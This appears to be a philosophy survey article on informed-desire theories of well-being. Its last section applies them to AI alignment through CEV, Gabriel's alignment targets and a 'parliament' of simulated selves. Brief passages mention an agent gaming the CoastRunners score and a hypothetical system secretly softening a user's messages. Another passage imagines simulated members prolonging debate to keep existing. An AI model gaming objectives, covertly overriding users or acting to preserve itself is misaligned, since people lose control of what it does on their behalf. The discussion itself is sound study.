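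Rawls's details also make the case a poor test of desire theories in particular. Because counting grass is the man's only pleasure, a hedonist would agree that it is the best life available to him, and many objectivists include pleasure on their lists of goods. The case is harder if the man is fully informed and wants to count grass but doesn't enjoy it. Allan Gibbard's example of an ideally coherent anorexic, who cannot stand being plump enough to stay alive, is harder still. A theorist who accepts the verdict about the grass may reasonably hesitate here, and Sobel admits that subjectivists have more work to do on such cases.

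So the dilemma does not refute the theory, but a theorist who defends it must accept that some very strange lives are good for the people who want them. If she changes the idealisation to avoid this conclusion, she faces the first form of the objection again.

### Why improve a watch?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) gives the most developed version of the challenge. He asks why someone who thinks that desires *make* things good should want to improve the desires first. The challenge would apply even if full-information theories gave the right answer in every case, which Enoch grants for the sake of argument.

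He compares this with finding out the time. It makes sense to charge your watch's battery or have its mechanism cleaned to make it more reliable, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, then, in a passage quoted by Sobel, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and a flat battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, if a woman's desires make things good for her, there seems to be no independent answer for her improved desires to get right.

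Enoch concludes that subjectivists must choose between actual and informed desires. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, but doing so gives hopeless verdicts. Informed desires give better verdicts, but the obvious reason to consult them is that informed people are better at finding out what is good independently of anyone's desires. Derek Parfit agreed with Enoch, and several other philosophers have made similar arguments.

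Enoch considers four reasons a subjectivist might give for idealising. The watch example illustrates what he calls the "natural answer", that idealising makes desires more reliable. He accepts this as a good reason to improve a procedure, but only someone who uses informed desires as evidence of a person's good can appeal to it.

The subjectivist could instead point out that informed desires give the right verdicts. Enoch thinks a theory needs something else in its favour, because in principle we could construct many theories that fit our judgements equally well. When he calls the move from actual to informed desires ad hoc, he means that a theorist who makes it only to escape the counterexamples is patching her theory.

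David Lewis suggested a reason based on how people ordinarily justify their choices. When someone doesn't know whether a job would be good for her, she tries to imagine it more fully, and she trusts her desires more once she has. Enoch replies that this practice doesn't support the constitutive reading, because people ordinarily assume, perhaps wrongly, that some things are good independently of what they want. They try to imagine the job because they think it will help them see whether it is one of those things.

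The last reason allows for this mistake. A subjectivist can say that the ordinary view of value is confused and offer an improved one that preserves most of our practice. Enoch concedes that his arguments do not count against this revisionary version. Its defenders still have to argue for it, but they can appeal to how people justify their choices without accepting what those people assume about value. The concession matters because Sobel says that Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all proposed their theories in this revisionary spirit.

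In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends revising our view of reasons for action in this way. Some philosophers draw on the science of vision to define colours by how things look to perceivers, even though colours may seem to belong to objects whether or not anyone sees them. These philosophers can specify an ordinary perceiver in normal light, so that lettuce still counts as green when seen under a red lamp. Jurjako thinks we can revise our view of reasons similarly and still distinguish true judgements from false ones. Attila Tanyi objects that revising our view of colours changes little of importance, whereas reasons might lose their authority if they depended on our responses.

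Jurjako also questions whether ordinary people are objectivists, citing surveys of how people think about morality. Another critic, Yifan Sun, thinks these surveys favour neither side. Jurjako replies that a neutral result would be enough for him, because Enoch's argument requires people to assume objectivism. But the surveys are mostly about morality, and someone could be an objectivist about whether cruelty is wrong but not about which career would be good for them.

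### Sobel's reply to Enoch

In his 2009 reply, Sobel doubts that full-information theorists choose their idealisation to get answers they already accept. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want, so idealising would be an odd way to get particular answers. This point has some force, but obscurity can also help a theorist who is fooling herself. If nobody can check what an informed grass-counter would want, she can say that he would stop counting grass without being proved wrong.

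Sobel's more important argument is that Enoch has overlooked a reason for idealising, which is that full information is supposed to give a person an accurate understanding of what each option would be like. In Sobel's ice-cream test, the testers similarly try to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. They are trying to get right what the ice cream tastes like, not how good it is for her, so they don't need to believe that some flavour is already her favourite, independently of what she likes.

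This rationale comes from the subjectivist's own starting point. If X is good for a woman because she wants X, we need to be sure that X is what she wants. Sobel allows that people do, in an ordinary sense, want things they misunderstand. But he thinks a desire is less genuinely *for* its object if it would disappear once the person knew what the object was like. Informed desires are better in this respect, whether or not they agree with our intuitions about what benefits people.

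Sobel also mentions an argument, in the spirit of David Hume, that because the role of reason is to find out what is true, desires formed with full knowledge of the facts are as rational as desires can be. He sets this argument aside because it does not fit what many subjectivists ask for. Williams requires only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately.

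Enoch also claims that subjectivists should count actual desires by default. Subjectivism is attractive because it holds that a person's good engages her, and Enoch takes "her" to mean the person as she actually is. Sobel thinks this demands too much. If he would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits him even if he has no desire for it now, and a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Actual desires can also be alien to the person who has them, as when a smoker hates his craving for cigarettes. Counting every actual desire therefore does not guarantee that a person's good will engage her.

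Enoch could have defended a less extreme default, such as Donald Hubin's, which counts only what people actually want for its own sake and uses information to find the means to it. But Enoch wrote that this restriction faces a challenge "exactly analogous" to the one for idealisers. Sobel infers that Enoch's default includes all of a person's desires, even her mistaken desires for means. This makes it hard to see why subjectivists should treat that default as their natural starting point.

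Enoch rejected Sobel's answer in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does seem to have shown that Enoch's general claim is too strong, since a subjectivist can want an accurate view of the options without believing that any of them is good independently of desire. But Sobel's rationale is less complete than it may seem.

This explanation works best when information removes a desire, as it would for the woman set on the doomed marriage. But a man who has never heard of pineapples has no desire for them that information could make more accurate. Sobel also counts desires that accurate information would create, and making existing desires more accurate does not explain why these should count. He can say, as he does about butter pecan, that the man's existing tastes connect him with the fruit. This is plausible for pineapple, but less so for a way of life that a person would want only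 after it had changed her.

The rationale also supports only conditions that improve a person's understanding of her options. It supports telling the drinker that his glass contains petrol, but it supports Harsanyi's calm state of mind and Brandt's repeated exposure only if they help someone understand what an option is like. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot provide an accurate forecast. Even if Enoch's objection fails, a full-information theorist still has to explain how the informed self could get such a forecast.

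### Does the reason for starting from desire survive?

Dorsey thinks that both Sobel's and Enoch's sides have failed to distinguish the very different roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. He holds that the central idea of subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not idealised in the way most subjectivists think.

Suppose a tired nurse says that she no longer cares about her patients. We could let her sleep and ask her again, to find out what she already cares about. We could also tell her more about nursing and see what she would want then. Subjectivists have an obvious reason to let her sleep first, because they want a person's good to depend on her real attitudes and not on whatever she says when exhausted. They need a further reason to give her new information that might change those attitudes. An argument for one kind of idealising therefore need not support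 every kind, though this doesn't settle how much information a theory should include.

Königs (2022), in *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?*, questions the idea that a person's good must "fit" her or "resonate" with her, which some philosophers call the beating heart of subjectivism. He thinks a statement of this idea must meet three criteria to support subjectivism, which he calls distinctness, exclusiveness and explicitness, and he argues that no existing statement meets all three.

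If the usual claim that a person's good must "fit her" just means that it must be something she would want, the claim restates subjectivism without independently supporting it. If it means that she would enjoy the thing once she had it, an objectivist who thinks friendship benefits only people who enjoy it could agree. And if "fit" remains a metaphor, nobody can tell which theories satisfy the claim.

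Idealising makes the difficulty worse. Full-information theories may fail a requirement that a person's good fit her as she is now. They do meet a requirement that it fit her informed self, but so easily that this gives them little support.

Sobel offers a more modest claim that may avoid part of the problem. He finds Railton's version of the resonance requirement compelling, but admits that using it as a premise could beg the question against many reasonable views. He therefore limits his own claim, the Minimal Resonance Constraint, to matters of mere taste. If someone chooses between chocolate and vanilla, or flannel and cotton pyjamas, only to please himself, an option benefits him only if it appeals to him, at least if he is rational and aware.

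This claim is much harder to deny, but it proves much less. Sobel presents it as the first stage of a defence of subjectivism, and the theorist still has to argue that what holds for ice cream also holds for careers, friendships and religious lives. An objectivist can agree about the ice cream and say that pleasure is what benefits people in matters of taste.

### A test for the idealisation

A theorist can apply the neutrality test to the whole idealisation, as well as to single repairs, by asking whether she can describe it without ruling any object of desire in or out. Sobel calls an idealisation *procedural* if it does not directly rule out any option as something the idealised person could want, and *substantive* if it requires that person to want what is independently worth wanting.

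The word "directly" matters because information about petrol will make almost everyone refuse to drink it, but through what they already care about. The procedure still allows for someone who knows all about petrol and wants to drink it. Requiring that the informed self not want petrol would be a substantive condition, even though it would give the same result for nearly everyone.

Besides passing this test, the idealisation must help to reveal what the person herself cares about. Sobel points out that a theory could privilege the desires people have on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat or when on heroin. None of these conditions presupposes that some things are worthier of desire than others, but they are arbitrary.

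| Condition on the informed self | Does it rule any object of desire in or out? | Does it help to show what the person cares about? |
|---|---|---|
| Knows accurately what each option is like | No | Yes, because her desire responds to the option as it is |
| Has consistent preferences | Not directly | Often, though she could become consistent in several ways |
| Has the desires she has on Tuesdays | No | No |
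| Has no wish to count grass | Yes | Only if she already rejects that life |
| Wants what is worth wanting | Yes | No, because it replaces her concerns with a standard |

Some conditions are harder to classify. Parfit imagines someone who knows he will be in agony later but does not care now about avoiding it, even after reasoning as well as the procedure requires. Most people think he has a reason to avoid it. Sobel thinks vivid information would cure most real people of this indifference, but he grants that it might not cure everyone. He therefore adds the principle that a person who reasons well cares now about what she will care about later, after reasoning well at that later time.

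Parfit denied that subjectivists were entitled to such a principle. Sobel replies that it doesn't specify what anyone should care about in the first place. If the man would mind the agony, he should care about avoiding it, and the same goes for missing a day with his lawn. The principle does not mention agony, so it passes the test as stated. But it requires a particular pattern of concern over time, and someone who cares only about today might say that this pattern is not his own. The principle is therefore less secure on the second question in the table than a requirement to give him accurate information.

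Another objection is that too many idealisations pass this check. Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, argues that we cannot choose between possible constraints without looking at their results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. Sobel answers that the aim of forecasting accurately can guide the choice. That aim gives us good reason to prefer a vivid description of a convent to a vague one, but it helps less when two equally accurate presentations lead to different desires, or when one theorist wants accuracy about how an option would feel and another wants accuracy about everything it involves.

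Suppose a theorist decides that an informed self who wanted to count grass would have to be defective, whatever that self knew. Her conditions then fail the test, but she can still use the informed self as evidence about which lives are good, since people who understand their options will often choose well. To explain what is wrong with the informed grass-counter's life, however, she will have to say why counting grass is not worth doing.

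## Asking for less information, or none

Many objections to full-information theories arise because the informed self has to know so much. Someone convinced by these objections could require only as much information as an ordinary person can use, or require none and rely on the desires people actually have. She would no longer need a judge who had experienced every possible life, but she would again have to deal with the poison, the pineapple and the other cases that made idealising attractive.

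### Limited information

Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments affect only theories on which the informed self knows everything about the person's options. He suspects that people exaggerate the gap between these theories and ones that require less information because they confuse two distinctions. They associate limited information with a personal point of view, and full information with a standpoint from which things look the same to everyone. But on a theory like Railton's, informed selves can have every relevant fact and still want different things for different people. A theorist can therefore reduce the informed self's information without changing anything else in the theory.

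Fumagalli defends a theory of this kind. He distinguishes *ideal* preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from *informed* preferences, which she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options. Informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent. He thinks the usual criticisms count against theories based on actual or ideal preferences, but not against his, which is based on informed preferences.

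Robert Sugden and other economists object that such theories assume everyone has an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences are hidden by their mistakes. Fumagalli replies that a theorist only has to state the conditions a preference must meet, without supposing that a hidden agent has it. Economists can check some of these conditions, whereas no comparable test could show what Railton's A+ wants. For example, eye-tracking data can show whether shoppers looked at all the options, and factual questions can show whether they understood them.

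Deciding what sets the limit is difficult. Rosati's "ordinary optimal conditions" include awareness of the available information, but this has the same problem as Brandt's limit. If nobody could detect the poison in the thirsty woman's glass, drinking from it would count as good for her.

A better limit is what the person could take in if somebody told her. The woman can understand that a glass contains poison, even if nobody is in a position to tell her. The man who has never tried pineapple needs only one bite. For Clara, who was choosing between a convent and a family, her good depends on what she would want after learning as much about both lives as she can, so the theory doesn't need a judge who has lived both. But if she can learn very little about the convent without living there, the theory may rank the two lives on poor information.

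Limiting the information to what a person can understand also makes her good depend oddly on her abilities. A two-year-old does not want a measles vaccination and cannot understand the reason for it, so the theory seems to imply that the vaccination is not good for him. The theorist could count what the child will want when he is older, but then his later desires, rather than better information, would explain why the vaccination is good for him.

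Fumagalli allows the amount of information required to vary with the person and the choice. This is sensible in practice. People need to know more before agreeing to surgery than before ordering dessert, and the obvious reason is that surgery makes a bigger difference to how well their lives go. But if informed preferences are supposed to determine what is good for people, the theorist can't use what is good for them to decide how informed those preferences must be. She could instead stop adding facts once no further fact would change the person's preference, but this amounts to requiring every fact that matters, which is full information again.

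Fumagalli accepts that economists rely on some evaluative assumptions when they reconstruct people's preferences, and he thinks the notion of welfare itself makes this unavoidable. Relying on such assumptions seems acceptable for someone assessing a policy, but it is more awkward for a philosopher who wants to explain a person's good entirely by her desires.

### Actual desires and the poisoned glass

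Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, rejects idealisation and holds that a person's well-being consists in the occurrence of what she actually desires. He opposes what he sees as a consensus among desire theorists in favour of hypothetical desires. He considers two reasons for idealising: people want some things only because of false beliefs, and they fail to want others because they lack true ones. He thinks neither reason is good enough.

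His treatment of the poison depends on what counts as a desire. Heathwood attributes to him the view that there are no merely instrumental desires. If so, the woman desires only to quench her thirst, and on the simple theory she would not benefit from drinking the glass if it contained petrol. But if it contained poisoned water that quenched her thirst before making her ill, her desire would be fulfilled, and the theory would need something more to explain why drinking is bad for her.

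Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, offers an explanation using the similar case of a thirsty man beside a polluted river. He tests a theory that counts only what people want for its own sake, and it scores lives in the way he suggested for the father with the insurance policy:

> Welfare = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Suppose the woman's desire to quench her thirst has a strength of 8, and her desires to sleep, to work tomorrow and to be free of pain each have a strength of 10. If she drinks, she satisfies the first desire but the illness frustrates the other three, so she scores 8 − 30 = −22. If she refuses, she stays thirsty but satisfies the other three, so she scores −8 + 30 = 22. The theory therefore implies that drinking is much worse for her overall, without relying on what she would want if informed.

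Heathwood accepts that quenching her thirst would still be good *in itself* for her. To make this plausible, he asks us to compare only the first few minutes, before anyone falls ill. During those minutes, someone who has drunk is better off than someone with a parched throat. This reply has the advantage of not depending on whether an informed person would lose the desire. The man with the cherry allergy might still long for the pie after learning about the allergy, but eating it would be bad for him overall.

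The theory needs one more condition to explain the doomed marriage. In Heathwood's version, a desire counts as satisfied only while the person still has it. Sidgwick compared some objects of desire to "Dead Sea apples", which turn to dust and ashes when eaten. If the woman stops wanting to be married soon after the wedding, the marriage benefits her only briefly, and the quarrels then frustrate her other desires.

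These methods do not handle every case of ignorance. Heathwood describes a smoker who resists intense cravings for a month because he wants to avoid cancer, and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. He would have died then anyway, so smoking would have made his last month better. Yet his desire not to smoke was always stronger, and he satisfied it. If he had known when he would die, he would probably have smoked, so a full-information theory gives the right answer.

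An actual-desire theorist could reply that the smoker wanted to avoid smoking only as a means to staying healthy. But Heathwood has come to doubt that we should exclude all desires for means. If a father badly wants to see top marks on his son's report card, and does, this seems good for him even if he wants the marks only for what they lead to. Heathwood would instead exclude the smoker's desire because abstaining never genuinely attracted him. This gives the right verdict, but it depends on Heathwood's distinction between being attracted to something and merely being disposed to pursue it.

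### Judging each outcome by the desires in it

The untasted fruit seems harder for these theories, because the man has no desire for it. In *Philosopher Spotlight* (2021), Lin summarises a 2019 paper in which he argues that subjectivists need not idealise people's attitudes. Under the paper's proposal, Same World Subjectivism, how good an outcome is for a person depends on the attitudes they would have in that outcome. If the man ate the pineapple, he would like it, so eating it would be good for him. If the woman drank the poisoned water, she would hate being ill, so being ill would be bad for her.

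Heathwood's theory can give much the same account of the fruit. When the man takes a bite, he starts to want the taste he is having, and this desire is satisfied for as long as it and the taste last. Neither theory requires us to imagine him with information he lacks. Both also avoid the bare formula's problem with acquired tastes. In James Griffin's example, giving a man caviar now would do him little good, because he would enjoy it only after training his palate.

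The proposal achieves much of what Sobel wanted from full information, since someone eating a pineapple responds to what it is really like. But people can have something for years without understanding it. A man may love his marriage and never learn that his wife is deceiving him. A theory can still imply that the deception is bad for him if he wants her to be honest. Heathwood thinks the simple theory is probably false, because it implies that people benefit when their desires about remote events are fulfilled without their knowledge. In the same dissertation, he defends a theory based on *perceived* satisfaction. This avoids the problem, but it seems to imply that the deceived husband is well off while the deception lasts.

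Using the desires a person has within each outcome also means that an outcome can score higher by giving them new desires and satisfying them. In a case Heathwood takes from Fred Feldman, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton when she overhears somebody say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She now wants not to be eaten by one, and this desire is satisfied. It would be strange to conclude that overhearing the remark made her better off. Heathwood thinks his restriction to genuine attraction solves this problem too.

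Lin does not accept subjectivism, partly because he thinks nearly all existing versions have implausible implications about newborn infants. He claims only that subjectivists can do without idealisation.

### Wants that have shrunk

People sometimes stop wanting what they have no chance of getting. Philosophers call preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences*, and they worry most about people whose desires have shrunk to fit deprivation or oppression. Suppose Asha grew up in a village where girls didn't go to school. As a child she longed to learn to read, but her parents never let her, and she eventually stopped wanting to. She now wants a dry roof, enough rice and her husband's good opinion, and she has all three.

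An actual-desire theory seems to imply that Asha is doing well, that reading lessons would not benefit her, and that a government could improve poor people's lives by persuading them to want less. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used cases like hers to argue against measuring well-being by whether people get what they want.

A full-information theorist can answer that Asha's informed self knows what reading is like and may want it for her. But if Asha learned very early that education was not for women like her, she might still believe this even if she knew all the facts. Some theorists would therefore count only the preferences she would have if she had formed them autonomously.

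In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) argues that it is a mistake to use autonomy or any other condition to erase or replace adaptive preferences. He also argues that the most natural subjectivism without idealisation can explain why Asha's well-being should not be limited to satisfying her current desires. He concludes that adaptive preferences count against idealising.

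The first of these claims is plausible. An autonomous Asha who had left the village at eighteen might not care about her husband's good opinion, but it would be odd to conclude that his good opinion does nothing for the actual Asha. Many adaptations are also harmless. A pilot who loses his sight and takes up the piano has adapted to what he can no longer do, and few people would discount his love of music. Heathwood likewise denies that an objectionable origin is enough to make a desire defective. He can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. This account helps if Asha still secretly envies women who can read, but not if she has adapted completely.

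One way to support Lemaire's second claim is to compare the lives open to Asha by the desires she would have in each. Suppose she now has five desires of strength 4, all satisfied, so her life scores 20. If she learned to read, she would have twelve desires of strength 6. Even if she satisfied only nine and the other three counted against her, her life would score 54 − 18 = 36. Learning to read could therefore be good for her although she doesn't want to learn now. The example also shows why persuading people to want less doesn't necessarily improve their lives, since a person with few, weak desires gains little from satisfying them.

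However, deprivation can make the remaining desires stronger. Someone who has often gone hungry may want her rice far more than a well-fed person wants anything on a menu. If each of Asha's five desires had a strength of 8, her present life would score 40, more than the life in which she learned to read. It seems wrong to conclude that she is better off illiterate because hunger has made her want rice so badly.

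The method also fails if Asha would never come to want to read, even after years of teaching. And if reading made her want to become a lawyer in a country that barred women from the profession, the theory might imply that she was better off without the lessons. A subjectivist can still say that her treatment is unjust, much as Heathwood says we dislike some lives because they lack dignity or achievement, not welfare. But people who object to her deprivation usually mean that it harmed her as well as wronged her. An objective-list theorist can say directly that it harmed her, if the theory counts knowledge as good for her whatever she wants.

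### How the theories compare

Most of these changes make no difference to the grass-counter, since he enjoys his life and has no conflicting desires. Heathwood adds that a lack of moral value can't make counting grass pointless, because collecting stamps and climbing rocks have none either. He also treats excellence and welfare as separate measures of a life.

The table shows what each kind of theory implies. For the actual-desire column, we assume that outcomes are compared by the desires a person would have in each one.

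| Case | Full information | Limited information | Actual desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking from the poisoned glass | Bad, because she would refuse if informed | Bad, if she could understand the danger when told | Bad overall, though quenching her thirst is good in itself | Bad, because it costs her health and what she could do with it |
| Eating the untasted fruit | Good, because he would want it if informed | Good, because one taste is enough to inform him | Good if he wants the taste once he has it | Good if enjoyment is on the list |
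| Teaching Asha to read | Good if her informed self wants it for her | Less certain, because limited information may leave her adaptation intact | Good if her new desires are satisfied often and strongly enough | Good if knowledge is on the list |
| Letting the grass-counter go on counting | Good, if he still prefers it when informed | Good, if he would still prefer it | Good, because it satisfies his desires | Good as enjoyment, but his life lacks other goods |

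A subjectivist could say more about the fruit and Asha by adopting a theory that Pallies proposed in December 2025. On this theory, our attitudes make something good for us when we are disposed to take pleasure in it. A man who would enjoy pineapple may have this disposition before his first bite, so the theory seems to count eating it as good for him even though he has never wanted it. Similarly, if Asha would delight in reading, it could already be good for her, even if she has completely stopped wanting to learn.

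The man only has to taste the pineapple to show his disposition, but Asha might need years of lessons and encouragement. By then she might enjoy reading even though she wasn't disposed to enjoy it when she started. The theorist would have to say how much Asha could change before her pleasure in reading stopped counting as evidence of a disposition she has now.

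## Setting informed desire as the target of an AI system

Even if informed desire doesn't determine a person's good, someone building an AI system to act on people's behalf still has to choose what it should aim at. Suppose a thirsty woman asks her household robot for the glass on the table, thinking it contains water when it actually contains bleach. A robot that serves literal requests would hand her the glass, while one that serves informed desires would bring her water.

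Some writers on AI took up the idea of informed desire because people sometimes ask for something that won't get them what they want. The AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B, which he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would not help him. People routinely correct each other's mistakes of this kind without a theory, but a machine's designer has to specify when the machine should depart from what someone asks for.

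### Six possible targets

Setting informed desire as an AI system's target is part of *alignment*, the task of making AI systems act according to people's values or intentions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six things a designer could align a system with.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take her words too literally |
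| Expressed intentions | What she means by her instructions | She may intend something harmful or misinformed |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Her behaviour may reflect addiction, malice or low expectations |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | She might still want to harm herself or others |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for her | Her interests may conflict with other people's |
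| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel illustrates the trouble with literal instructions using CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. An AI agent that had learned to maximise its score circled indefinitely, scoring highly without finishing the race. Following people's revealed preferences avoids this literalism but preserves their mistakes. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice.

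Gabriel says that informed preferences would prevent many errors that come from limited information and poor reasoning, and might be closer to what people really want. He also gives two reasons for caution. First, the designer has to apply "a corrective lens or filter" to the preferences she observes, so she can no longer take her target directly from the data. Second, if Hume is right that full information is compatible with any goal, a well-informed person could still want to hurt herself or someone else, so the designer may need further limits on what the system can do.

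A full-information theorist can accept that an informed person might benefit from committing a crime, because her theory is only about what is good for him. This is a problem for a designer, whose system would be helping him commit it. Some philosophers would solve this by adding that a rational person must have worthwhile goals, but Gabriel thinks people disagree too much about which goals those are. He prefers to combine several of the targets under moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

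### Running a person's decision again

Yudkowsky proposes that an advanced AI should do what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people we wish we were. He calls this *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. It covers everyone at once, and the system acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. crazy88 calls the version for one person Personal CEV, and argues that a designer may have to solve at least part of it before she can work out what humanity would want.

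A comment below the post by crazy88 describes the basic procedure. For the thirsty woman, it would work as follows:

1. The system observes her and builds a model that predicts her decisions. The model predicts that she will drink from the glass.
2. It separates what she wants for its own sake from what she believes about the world.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate information, including the fact that the glass contains bleach.
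4. It runs the model again. The model now refuses the glass and chooses water.

The second step is the hardest, because her behaviour doesn't show which part comes from her desires and which from her beliefs. Suppose she drinks from a glass of bleach. She may want water and think the glass contains water, or she may want bleach and know the glass contains it. Both explanations fit what she did, but after correcting any false beliefs, the robot would bring her water under the first and bleach under the second.

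Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that even a rule favouring simpler explanations cannot exclude the possibility that people act to frustrate their own preferences. They suggest that a system should assume people reason sensibly with limited time and attention, and give more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. These assumptions make the bleach-lover an unlikely hypothesis, but they build a view of human rationality into the procedure before it informs anyone.

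CEV also changes more than a person's beliefs. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He would also have the system count only the desires that Fred would want it to count. This rule resembles the suggestion that a theorist should allow the changes in desire that a person would now welcome, and it has the same weakness. If Fred were proud of hating Steve, the rule would give the system no reason to ignore his hatred.

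A person's informed desires cover everything she would want if informed, which may not all be good for her. In Overvold's example, a father kills himself so that his sons can go to college. A system that served his informed desires without restriction would help him make his death look like an accident. A designer who cares only about the father's good would have to exclude that desire, and she would then need an account of self-interested desires, which theorists have found hard to give.

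### An estimate instead of a definition

According to crazy88, a full-information theory has to give a plausible answer in every case because it is meant to define what it is for something to be good for someone. Personal CEV only has to help an AI learn what is good for someone, "to some reasonable but not necessarily perfect level of accuracy". Some of the standard objections are weaker against this evidential use of informed desires.

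The designer no longer needs a judge who has lived every possible life. To advise Clara about the convent, a system could combine what it knew about her with the reports of thousands of nuns and mothers. It would sometimes be wrong, but so would her friends, and their advice is still useful. An imperfect judge is also less of a problem, because a method of estimating a person's good can be useful despite errors that would refute a definition of it. Enoch asks why anyone should improve desires before consulting them, and the designer can easily answer that better-informed desires are more reliable evidence.

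The worry that an informed self might want the actual person to die is less clear. crazy88 thinks it counts equally against Personal CEV. Another comment below the post suggests a reply from behavioural economics. People usually feel a loss two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose an informed self is used to a life worth 100 and considers an actual life worth 60. It sees a loss of 40, which feels like 80 or more, and may conclude that the actual life is worse than no life. If the designer makes the model compare outcomes instead of losses, it will compare 60 with 0, the value of having no life. This reply assumes that the actual life has a value before anyone judges it, so only someone who is estimating a person's good can use it.

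Conflicts between idealisations are harder to dismiss as errors. Nadia's informed selves preferred medicine, music or farming depending on the order in which she learned about them, and none of these selves was mistaken. Even if the system predicted all three preferences perfectly, that would not settle which life it should help her towards. crazy88 accepts that the conflict between a person's informed selves at different ages is as much of a problem for Personal CEV as for full-information theories.

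Corrupted judges also remain a problem. If the honest official has vividly imagined what a bribe would buy, a model of him might accurately predict that he would take it. The commenter who raised the point about losses also proposes that a model predict an addict's craving without giving it the force it would have for the addict, and judge future experiences by the person's current values. This is Sidgwick's method again, which protects bad present values as well as good ones.

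The argument does least to answer the objection about authority. When Rosati's critics discuss the blunt woman, who hurts her friends without caring, only the truth of a theory is at stake. But suppose an AI system handles her messages and has worked out that her informed self, who is more empathetic, would want her to be gentler. If the system softens her messages to her friends without telling her, it is acting on concerns she doesn't share. A more accurate model of that informed self would give her no more reason to accept the changes.

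It is also unclear what the system is estimating. The commenter who described the basic procedure compares the designer's task to programming a computer to play chess. Telling a program to make "good moves" is no use, but the rules define which positions are wins, and therefore what perfect play is. No computer can calculate perfect play for the whole game, but a program can approximate it. There is no agreed rule for what counts as winning in Nadia's life. If the system is estimating her informed desires, there may be no single answer to approximate. If it is estimating her good, and that differs from her informed desires, the designer needs some idea of what her good is to know whether the estimates are useful. crazy88 judges the procedure by whether it leads to what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live", which is a reasonable practical test but doesn't settle what the system is estimating.

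### A parliament of possible selves

crazy88 responds to conflicting selves with a model inspired by Nick Bostrom. The system simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on her choices and make trades.

Trading could help Nadia's three informed selves reach a decision. A simple vote among them has no winner, because each option loses to another by a majority. But suppose the self that favours medicine cares little about where she lives, and the self that favours the farm mainly wants her to live in the country. They could agree to support a career as a rural doctor, which neither would have proposed, and outvote the self that favours music.

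crazy88 does not claim that the result would define what is good for anyone, only that people would know more about what they value if they learned how their own parliament had voted. This seems right, but the model has several weak points:

- No member has lived all the lives it votes on.
- If most of the possible paths would drive a person mad, choosing members at random could lead to what crazy88 calls "a vote by the mad". Choosing them more carefully requires a standard of sanity.
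- Accurate simulations of people might themselves matter morally, and the designer would then have responsibilities towards them.
- The members might still be prejudiced against the limited life of the actual person.

Commenters on the post add that the members might not act in her interests. They could prolong the debate to go on existing, or each could argue for whichever life would make her most like itself. One commenter asks why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept it as the final answer to conflicts between persons. A defender could say that the members at least share a past and many concerns. That makes bargaining easier, but the designer still has to choose the voting rule and the number of seats for each path. Nadia's parliament would give different advice if it had twenty seats for musicians and two for farmers.

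### Should preferences be the target at all?

Some critics think it is a mistake to target preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe much of current alignment research as "preferentist", meaning that it assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rationality requires this, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or of everyone combined. In the most prominent training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answers those people preferred.

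According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a preference only ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. A system given only the ranking will often go wrong with new options, because it has no information about what the person liked about the old ones. People may also lack a complete ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks severe poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equal, and giving each option a single score hides this.

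Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, which the people they affect would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, whatever its user preferred. But the paper also recommends replacing static preferences with informed ones "where possible", and the two ideas depend on each other. A good assistant would surely not pass a user a glass of bleach she had mistaken for water, and the obvious explanation is that she would not want it if she knew what it was. So the proposal still relies on informed desire, though no longer as the overall target.

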